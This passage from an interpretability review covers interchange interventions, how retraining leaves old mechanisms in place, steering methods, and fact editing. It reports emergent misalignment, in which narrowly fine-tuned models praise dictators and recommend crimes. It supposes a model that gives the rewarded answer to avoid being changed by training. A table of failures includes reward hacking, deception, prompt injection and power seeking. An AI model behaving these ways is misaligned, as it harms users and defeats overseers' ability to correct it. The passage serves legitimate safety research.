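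Such divergence is also common in practice. Grant and colleagues examined three methods on language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two conditions, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping with Boundless DAS. They compared the altered activations with natural ones by the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points of one set have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than that between two sets of natural activations.

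This does not invalidate the methods, because some divergence is harmless. A change in directions that don't affect the next layer leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. If a layer responds only to whether a value is positive or negative, an unusual combination of sizes is also harmless as long as the signs are right. Grant and colleagues agree with Wu and colleagues that using directions that have no effect can be harmless.

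Divergence is harmful when it activates a pathway that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit that assigns inputs to class A when any of three hidden units is active. One of those units is silent on every natural input. When they added the average difference between the classes to one class B example, the circuit's answer changed to A as expected, but only because the silent unit became active. The experiment would seem to show how the network recognises class A, even though natural members of class A never activate that unit.

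The damage can also stay hidden. In an extended version of the circuit, the altered example still gives the expected answer A in most contexts, but the answer becomes C when a separate context signal rises above 0.75. Natural inputs never produce C at that level. An experimenter who tested only lower levels would see nothing wrong. Whether a divergence is harmful therefore depends on the claim. A new activation pattern may be acceptable if the aim is to show that an edit works on a given set of prompts, but it may undermine a claim about how the network normally computes.

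To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the loss that DAS minimises. For each swap, they average the activations of natural inputs that already have the combination of variable values the swap should produce. The term penalises the distance between the swapped activation and this average, and any difference in direction. In the Alpaca experiment on price brackets, a small weight on this term brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA.

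Grant and colleagues also trained rotations using only a modified version of the loss, on a synthetic task with ten classes. This lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. The rotations also worked better on classes held out of training, and across 30 runs, those with less divergence in training tended to transfer better. These results are encouraging, but the task had just two meaningful dimensions, and Grant and colleagues warn that smaller divergence does not rule out an active hidden pathway.

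*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) turns the idea into a routine check for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The software measures how far a swapped activation lies from natural ones, relative to how much natural activations vary in each direction. It labels distant activations harmless if they barely change the score and harmful if they change it a lot. The distance is useful, but a "harmless" label can be wrong, because Grant and colleagues' example of hidden damage would look harmless until the context changed.

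### What should a claim have to pass?

A high IIA is a reason to investigate a proposed structure further. Five checks can then rule out some of the ways the score could be misleading.

| Check | What passing it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test on new kinds of input | The map has only memorised its training examples | Parasite features can also work on new inputs |
| Repeat the search on an untrained network | The score comes from the flexibility of the search or from the input alone | A trained network may use a different algorithm |
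| Remove the subspace, and random ones of the same size | The network can do the task just as well without the subspace | The subspace may matter for another reason |
| Map the outputs across the subspace | The map has joined a direction that sorts inputs to a separate one that changes answers | A two-dimensional map shows only part of a larger subspace |
| Measure the distance from natural activations | The effect depends on states far from any that the network normally enters | The new state may be natural for other inputs but not for these |

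The untrained control works best in two forms. Randomising the whole network shows what the search can achieve in an untrained network. But it also destroys the record of name order that the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 depended on, so this control could miss a false result of that kind. Randomising only the layer under test keeps the rest of the network intact, and this version showed that the layer's own weights were irrelevant.

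Removing a subspace is most informative when it greatly reduces accuracy and removing random subspaces does not. If accuracy hardly changes, that is evidence against the claim that the network relies on this subspace, though other parts may be compensating for the loss. The map of outputs helps here because it does not depend on whether the network can compensate. It shows whether natural activations already lie in the regions that produce the answers the high-level model assigns to them.

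The distance check could miss parasite features if it measures the distance to all natural activations. Their steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs, so a swap on a sentence about a man can produce an activation that is normal for a sentence with a plural subject. It is better to compare each swapped activation with activations from natural inputs that have the same variable values, as Grant and colleagues do in their loss.

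The Alpaca result on price brackets has passed the first two checks, because its subspaces worked on new brackets and a LLaMA with random weights failed the transfer tests. Grant and colleagues have since shown that the swaps in this experiment produce unusual activations, and that a different rotation can reduce the divergence without reducing accuracy. The swaps appear to control a comparison with the price limits. Removing the subspace and mapping its outputs would show whether Alpaca uses that comparison.

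## What does retraining change inside a model, and what can it leave in place?

Developers who dislike a model's behaviour usually retrain the model on examples of the behaviour they want, rather than look for the internal variable behind the old one. Like the original training, retraining measures error only at the output, so any internal change that produces the right answers on those examples reduces the error. The mechanism behind the old behaviour may disappear, or it may remain while something new overrides it, and the model can give the same answers to those examples in either case.

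### Eight inputs out of sixteen

One parity function returns 1 when the number of ones among four bits is even, and 0 otherwise. If a developer retrains a network on this function using only the eight inputs whose last two bits are equal, the network can get all eight right by ignoring those two bits and returning 1 exactly when the first two match. This works because the last two bits contain either no ones or two, so they don't change whether the total is even. In the other eight inputs, the last two bits contain a single one, which reverses the right answer, so this network gets all of them wrong.

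This shortcut and the true parity function both have zero error on the eight training inputs, so the training data give no reason to prefer either. There are 2^8 = 256 functions that fit those inputs, one for each way of assigning outputs to the other eight. Adding the missing inputs to the training data would leave only one function, though there would still be several ways to compute it.

An old mechanism can survive retraining because gradient descent may leave its weights unchanged. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit it leads out of, multiplied by how strongly the error depends on the unit it leads into. In the hand-built network that compares bits in pairs, the units P3 and P4 compare the last two bits, and both are 0 on all eight inputs. The weights leading out of them therefore never change. The weights leading into them don't change either,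 because by the usual convention a rectifier passes back no gradient when its sum is exactly zero. P3 and P4 will therefore go on comparing the last two bits, whatever new answers the developer sets as targets for these eight inputs and however long the retraining lasts. Only something that acts on the weights generally, such as the common practice of shrinking all of them slightly at each step, would gradually remove the comparison.

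Large models are rarely this tidy, so researchers have to look inside them before and after retraining.

### A wrapper around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, ran an experiment much like the parity example. They trained a small transformer on tasks over artificial strings, including counting how often a given letter occurs. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples involved counting the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. The model could do this by learning to count *b*, or by counting *a* as before and adding one.

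Models with almost no practice at counting *b* used the shortcut and did well only on strings that followed the pattern. Models with more practice learned to count *b* properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. When the data allowed more than one solution, a model's existing abilities helped determine which one it learned.

In the models that used the shortcut, a linear probe could usually still read the number of *a*s from the activations. Deleting 5 to 15 units restored the ability to count *a* and correspondingly reduced performance on the new task. The deletion is better evidence than the probe because it shows that the rest of the model could still use the old count. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a wrapper and conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying abilities.

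That conclusion depends on changing the weights in small steps during fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues used steps ten or a hundred times smaller than those in the original training, as developers often do. They also studied models compiled directly from a program, so that the mechanism was known in advance. In those models, larger steps redirected attention from *a* to *b*, but only when the data contained no shortcut.

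They also trained models to write short children's stories with various features, including plot twists, and then retrained them to leave the twists out. One retraining method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a model that had never trained on twists. But when later training encouraged twists, the retrained model started writing them again much sooner than the other model did, and probes suggested that it had kept most of its information about twists throughout.

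### Bypassed or strengthened

Preference training uses pairs of answers to teach a model which kind people prefer. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how one such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. For each prompt, the method minimises

L = −log σ(β·log P − β·log N)

P is the probability that the retrained model gives to the preferred continuation, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. N is the same ratio for the rejected continuation, β is a constant, and σ is the S-shaped function that Boundless DAS also uses. The loss falls as P increases relative to N. The formula depends on the model only through its output probabilities, so it does not specify how the model changes internally.

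The researchers made 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, but the model stopped improving after training on about 6,000 of them. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Before the retraining, Lee and colleagues had found where some of the toxicity came from. Each unit in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the unit's activation. Some of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely, and subtracting one of them from the activations made the text less toxic. Preference training hardly changed these vectors. Instead, tiny adjustments across many earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that activate their units, so the units responded less strongly and added less of the toxic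 vectors. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the old behaviour could return, and they offer this as an explanation of why safety training is sometimes easy to undo.

These small, widely spread changes differ from the compact wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because preference training, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, discourages departures from the original model. Neither group tested this explanation.

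Retraining can also strengthen a mechanism. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked why Llama-7B gets better at keeping track of objects after training on arithmetic. Their prompts described seven objects in seven labelled boxes, and the model had to name the object in one of them. In the original model, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the whole model's accuracy when they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions.

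| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing further | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, through a small add-on to the weights | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, changing all the weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. To find out what the heads do, Prakash and colleagues swapped the heads' outputs between prompts, much as in an interchange intervention. In all four models, some heads pass along the position of the right box, and others use that position to fetch the object. When the researchers copied the fetching heads' outputs from an arithmetic model into the original model on the same prompt, the original's accuracy rose to match the arithmetic model's.

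This is good evidence that the two models work the same way, since the other model's activations worked in the original without any translation. But "enhances" understates the change a little, because training added many more heads to do the same job. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included roughly all of the original 72.

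Other kinds of retraining may change the coordinates in which a model stores information. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the small language model Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The inputs were 400 questions, half mathematical and half factual. In both versions, a single direction in the activations separated the two kinds almost perfectly, but the direction had turned by about 63° on average (a cosine of 0.453).

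A method that counted words also separated the questions almost perfectly, so the direction may reflect little more than vocabulary. Nabi did not run the reinforcement learning, and other differences between the two versions could account for some of the rotation. Still, the result suggests that if a model is trained further, an old probe, or a rotation learned by distributed alignment search, may no longer detect information even if the model still contains it.

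### When a narrow lesson spreads

Prakash and colleagues concluded that if fine-tuning mainly strengthens what a model already contains, careful training of the base model should greatly reduce the risk that fine-tuning introduces dangerous behaviour. A year later, Betley and colleagues showed that models might already contain a lot of dangerous behaviour for fine-tuning to strengthen.

Researchers fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of code with deliberate security flaws. A model trained this way began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a list of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when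 the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change. Training had also taught the model something about the kind of author who would write such code without saying why.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to look for what fine-tuning had changed inside a model. They first selected the features whose activations differed most before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model along those features to see which ones affected its answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe this two-step method in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Several of the features corresponded to misaligned characters, and one "toxic persona" feature had an especially strong effect.

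*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in other models. Only 7 to 27% of features changed, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change. Features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to get around restrictions became stronger, while those for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became weaker.

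Features that change alongside behaviour need not cause it, so Nadaf intervened during the training of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. Nadaf summarised these differences in a four-dimensional subspace for each of four unrelated subject areas. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, which suggests that the model already had a shared representation of recklessness.

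Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow harmful data while removing this subspace from the activations at every step. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked learning altogether rather than only preventing the misalignment from generalising.

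Attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights after training failed, and in one case the subspace largely re-formed. Nadaf also could not reproduce the original finding's striking contrast between training on insecure code and training on the version for a security course. After training on the insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the security-course version.

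Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide further evidence that the starting model matters. Its activations on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Gradient descent from a given starting point seems to reach similar internal solutions repeatedly, even though the training data may allow many others.

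Studies disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and proposes that smaller models do not reliably develop it. That is hard to reconcile with Nadaf's results at 14 billion parameters, or with *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), in which models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of 168 prompts outside those subjects. The studies used different data and tests, and Nadaf cautions against comparing rates from different sets of questions.

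*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models usually learn the intended task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early prevented the misalignment and kept more than 90% of task performance.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers made the lengths equal, they could switch the models repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They conclude that the phenomenon is brittle and that evidence for a stable internal signature is limited. I think the interventions on persona features are good evidence about the models researchers tested, but they do not yet support a general account of how the effects of narrow training spread.

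### The expected answer for another reason

A model that could reason about its own training would create a further difficulty. Such a model might judge one answer to be right but predict that training will reward another, and give the second answer to avoid being changed by training. If the reward depends only on the answer, it would be the same as for a model that judged that answer correct, even though the two models could behave differently once training is over.

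### Leaving material out

Developers can also try to keep an ability from forming by removing the relevant material from the training data before the original training. This should work best for knowledge that a model cannot infer from everything else it learns, such as an obscure fact.

The children's stories allow a direct comparison between leaving material out and training it away. The model that had never trained on twists was slower to start writing them than the retrained models, so it seems to have had less to revive, but it caught up with enough further training. Leaving material out also requires developers to know in advance what they will want to exclude, and repeating the original training of a large model whenever a new problem appears would be extremely expensive.

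### How well retraining works

Retraining is the standard tool for correcting bad behaviour because it is cheap, often works and needs no theory of the model's internals. The most systematic recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain small open models to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on a single processor and could not use a stronger model as a teacher.

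For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model scored 0.6 before retraining and 0.9 afterwards, the method closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of this measure over three to five benchmarks, so the mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The table gives their best reported result for each kind of behaviour.

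| Failure | What the model did wrong | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploited a measure of success instead of doing what the user wanted | 96 |
| Deception | said things it represented as false when under pressure | 82 |
| Prompt injection | obeyed instructions hidden in data | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | complied with disguised harmful requests | 67 |
| Social bias | let a person's demographic group affect what it wrote | 60 |
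| Privacy violation | revealed or used personal information improperly | 57 |
| Power seeking | took covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | made claims that its source did not support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | answered confidently when it did not know | 39 |
| Sycophancy | gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26 |

These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of dozens or hundreds of attempts. But for all ten failures, the improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents never saw. For prompt injection, the benchmark they saw used plain text, while the hidden one tested an agent using tools. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations where another AI model invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour, the retrained models did better in almost every comparison. A shortcut like the one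 in the parity example would have failed many of these tests.

When the agents tried to improve the score on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. The parity example would lead us to expect this, since a wider range of tests rules out more of the wrong solutions.

About three quarters of the methods trained a model partly on its own outputs. For sycophancy, nearly all of them had the model produce answers that did not give in to the user, then trained it to answer that way more often. The model could evidently give such answers already, which fits Prakash and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can strengthen existing mechanisms.

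The study could measure only roughly how much the improvements reduced other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. But the samples were small, and a method could lose around 11 points on one of these tests without being rejected. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

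Another experiment used a model much closer to the strongest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap across the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The full safety training also has aims beyond these ten failures.

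All of these tests measure behaviour, so they do not show whether the training removed the old mechanisms, bypassed them or strengthened something else. A company that wants its chatbot to stop flattering people may not need to know which of these happened. This matters if the model will be trained further, because a bypassed mechanism may come back into use. Anthropic acknowledges that the study did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

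## Does intervening on a located variable change behaviour better than retraining?

Sometimes it does, but not as a rule. In direct comparisons on two small Gemma models, simple steering vectors did far worse than fine-tuning, while the best learned interventions often did better than fine-tuning. A well-written prompt did almost as well as the best interventions and damaged unrelated abilities less. These tests compare ways of controlling output, and none of the interventions started from a variable that had passed an interchange test.

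### Four ways to edit an activation

Let h be the activation vector at one layer, v a direction of length 1, and v·h the distance that h extends along v. There are four common edits:

- Add a vector: h + αv
- Replace a value: h + (c − v·h)v
- Erase a direction: h − (v·h)v
- Learn a low-rank edit: h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here α is a strength and c is the new value. The last formula comes from *ReFT* (2024), which introduced representation fine-tuning. R has a few perpendicular rows of length 1 that span a small subspace, and Wh + b gives the new values for that subspace. Training adjusts R, W and b while the model's own weights stay frozen. For a layer of 4,096 units and a subspace of four dimensions, R, W and b contain 32,772 trainable numbers in total.

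The idea grew out of research on interchange interventions. Replacing Wh + b in the formula with the source input's values, R·h_s, gives the swap that distributed alignment search (DAS) performs. The other edits are special cases of the formula. When v is the only row of R, setting W = R and b = α adds a vector, setting W = 0 and b = c replaces the value, and setting both W and b to zero erases it.

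| Edit | What the user must supply |
|---|---|
| Add | A direction that affects the output, and a strength, usually found by trial |
| Replace | A direction or subspace that carries the variable, and the value it should have |
| Erase | A direction that carries the information, and a reason to think zero is a neutral value |
| Learn | Examples of the desired output, and the layers and tokens to edit |

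In the parity network with the rotated layer, A equals (U1 − U2)/√2. The engineer from the earlier example wants this network to ignore X1 and X2, so it should return 1 exactly when X3 equals X4. Replacing A with 0 gives the desired answer on all 16 inputs. Erasing A's direction does too, but only because it sets A to 0, which happens to be the value the engineer wants. If the network represented A as −1 or 1, erasing would still set it to 0, which no input would produce.

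Subtracting 1 along A's direction works less well. It turns 1 into 0 as intended, but it also turns 0 into −1, and the network then gives the wrong answer on the four inputs where X1 equals X2 and X3 equals X4. An engineer who tested only inputs with A = 1 would not notice these errors. Retraining or a learned edit could also produce the desired behaviour from enough examples, without anyone knowing that A exists.

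### Five hundred concepts

The largest early comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The task was to make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. For each of 500 concepts, the researchers generated 72 responses that expressed the concept and added 72 that did not. They used these to fit steering vectors and to fine-tune Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

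A language model then judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (C), related to the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets 0. This scoring penalises a vector so strong that the model can only write about bridges. The table gives the results for interventions at layer 20. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two thin matrices to existing weights, and LoReFT is the learned edit described above.

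| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights (20 concepts) | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| One learned direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.091 | 0.108 |

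Methods that learned an edit from its effect on the output generally did better than those that took a direction from the activations. How well a method detected a concept poorly predicted how well it steered the model. Linear probes and differences between average activations detected concepts equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.94, but the probes' directions were much worse for steering. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected a concept gave slightly worse steering than choosing one by its published description.

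How well a probe's direction steers behaviour can also depend on the model. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next in a story that a model was writing. The predictions were at least as good for Gemma-4-31B as for OLMo-3.1-32B. Adding the probe's direction for social events changed the number of social events OLMo wrote at the two highest of six strengths, with some loss of quality. In a smaller pilot of 30 stories per condition, the same kind of intervention gave no comparable control over Gemma.

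### What changed in 2026

Poor labels account for some of the sparse autoencoders' low scores. AxBench relied on automatically written descriptions of what each feature represents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features to the tags that people give their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. On several of these sites, the matched features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. But they kept only the 50 best matches, and the LoRA score came from other concepts. Their result shows that good features exist for some concepts, but these may not include the one a developer wants to steer.

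Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, made a larger advance by treating a prompt as an intervention on activations. They ran a model on the same response with and without a steering instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally hard. They therefore trained an edit whose strength depends on the current activation:

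h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b determine how strongly it applies at each token. With one such edit at every layer, trained to reproduce the activations that the prompt causes, the method scored 0.871 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.120 on the larger one. On both models it scored higher than prompting and the best LoRA results Heyman and Vandeputte list (0.793 and 0.631).

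The varying strength explains only part of the improvement. Constant vectors at every layer, trained to imitate the prompt in the same way, scored 0.783 and 1.053, so much of the improvement seems to come from the training target and from intervening at every layer. Because the method learns by imitating a prompt, it needs one that already works, which makes it less of an alternative to prompting than it appears from the scores.

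*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) also narrowed the gap with fine-tuning. A trained "shift adapter" came within 6% of LoRA at steering Gemma-2-2B on the same 500 concepts.

### Side effects

An intervention should change what it targets and leave everything else unchanged. Canby and colleagues (2025) call these two properties completeness and selectivity, and define an intervention's reliability as their harmonic mean. If an intervention is 90% complete but 50% selective, its reliability is 64%. Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between the two in the methods they tested.

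AxBench measures selectivity only through relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. The table shows some of its results for Gemma-2-9B on the scale from 0 to 2, measured against the unmodified model. "Gated steering" is Heyman and Vandeputte's method applied at every layer.

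| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, four other languages | Loss of fluency, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Gated steering | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Difference between averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

On this model, gated steering is better than LoRA. It made the model express the concept much more strongly, with about the same losses in English and a smaller loss of relevance in the other languages. The choice is less clear on the smaller model, where gated steering increased concept expression more (1.31 against 1.08) but lost more relevance (0.48 against 0.30).

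Neither method is as selective as a prompt. Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects into one score, and any steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also had a worse score. To check whether this depended on equal weighting, they tried a million random weightings. When they drew weightings uniformly, prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them on both models. When they drew weightings that heavily favoured a few side effects, prompting remained unbeaten in 89% on one model and 92% on the other.

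Weak steering towards certain concepts had the side effect of raising Gemma-2-2B's score on a general knowledge test, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues suggest that the concept and the ability share part of their representation. If so, choosing the steering strength more precisely would not change one without affecting the other.

Editing fewer tokens can reduce the damage. A steering vector usually acts on the prompt and every token the model then writes. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the vector to only a few prompt tokens and train its strength together with its direction. The edit still affects later tokens because attention heads read information from the edited ones. These vectors outperformed the usual kind on AxBench and offered a better compromise between general ability and resistance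 to users who tried to suppress the concept.

These results do not settle how steering compares with retraining in general. Yang and colleagues trained LoRA on only 72 positive examples per concept, changed weights in just four layers, and tested it at a single strength. The task also suits prompting, since the models had extensive training in following instructions. Getting a model to mention bridges is quite different from making it less deceptive. Prompting may not be enough to reduce deception, and retraining has had measurable success.

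### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to change it. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to locate a fact in a model. It adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right city. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 on the clean sentence to 0.001 on the noisy one.

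To edit a fact, they mainly used ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Edits did not work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects, although they should if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

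This is partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But the result also held for three other editing methods and for different goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much unexplained, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the researchers edited the model to give the right answer on the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses, a task of little practical value.

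Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could store the fact, though only some do.

An edit's success is poor evidence of where information is located if the edit can also succeed elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on truthfulness. An earlier method had picked out certain attention heads as the place where a model represents truth, and simple edits to those heads made answers more truthful than the same edits to random heads did. When Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit to each set of heads, the edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well as those to the chosen heads. The original difference had depended on how the earlier researchers constructed their edits.

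A successful edit can reveal little about where a network computes a variable. We can make the parity network answer 1 on every input by subtracting 1 just before the final rectifier, but the network does not compare X1 with X2 at the output.

### Why swaps can still be informative

An editing experiment tests whether *some* change at a given place produces the desired output. An interchange intervention on fixed units leaves much less freedom in choosing the change, because the source input determines the new value and the high-level model determines which answer counts as a success. Subtracting a constant at the output cannot pass this test, because it gives the same answer for every source input.

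A variable that passes an interchange intervention test in one place may also exist in others. If a network computes A early and carries it through three layers, a swap can succeed in any of them, and a weight edit might work best somewhere else. Interchange interventions give information about what a representation carries and what later layers do with it, but they do not show which weights produced it or which are easiest to change. Hase and colleagues draw a similar distinction, and still regard causal tracing as useful evidence of where information about a fact appears.

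Wang and Veitch's criticism applies more strongly to DAS than to swapping fixed units, because DAS searches for a subspace that produces the desired answers. Parasite features and divergent activations show that such a search can succeed for the wrong reason. A natural extra control is to repeat the search at random locations, as Wang and Veitch did with edits.

### Intervening during training

Developers can also combine intervention with retraining. Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a character trait such as flattery. To find one, the researchers have the model answer questions with instructions to show the trait, then with instructions to avoid it, and subtract the average activations for the second set of answers from those for the first.

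Simple persona vectors give limited control at run time. Heyman and Vandeputte scored how strongly three models expressed the traits "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" from 0 to 100, holding every method to the coherence that prompting achieved. The models scored 29 to 35 with the simple vectors, 72 to 96 with prompts, and 84 to 96 with gated steering at every layer.

The vectors may be more useful during fine-tuning. If the training data favour flattery, gradient descent will shift the activations towards it. Anthropic's researchers therefore added the flattery vector during training and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the shift, the weights need to change little to produce it, and the finished model should then flatter less than one trained normally. The researchers found that this limited unwanted changes in character and harmed general ability less than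 subtracting the vector from the finished model.

Nadaf's experiment on recklessness instead removed the subspace throughout fine-tuning, which also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data. Adding the vector leaves the direction available to the rest of the network, so it should interfere less with what the developer wants the model to learn.

### Edits that have to last

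Most tests of an intervention measure its effect on a single answer, but some edits must keep working after the experimenter stops applying them. This is difficult because a network transforms its state at every step. If each step shrinks an edit by 20%, only 7% of it remains after 12 steps, and if each step enlarges it by 20%, it grows almost ninefold.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, studied this in a recurrent network that predicts the motion of two colliding discs. They wanted to change one component of a disc's velocity inside the network's 192-number state, then let the network predict the next 12 steps with no further input or correction. The edit was

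z_new = z + U·c

The few directions in U come from the differences between runs with and without a velocity change. A simple formula calculates c from the discs' current state and the requested change, so nobody has to run the altered case first.

Four directions were enough for the edit to set the network on the intended path. Liu and Chen had decided in advance that the procedure would count as replicated if it succeeded in at least two of three newly trained networks, and it met that criterion. It also worked for changes to both components of a disc's velocity at once, although they had fitted the formula only to changes in one.

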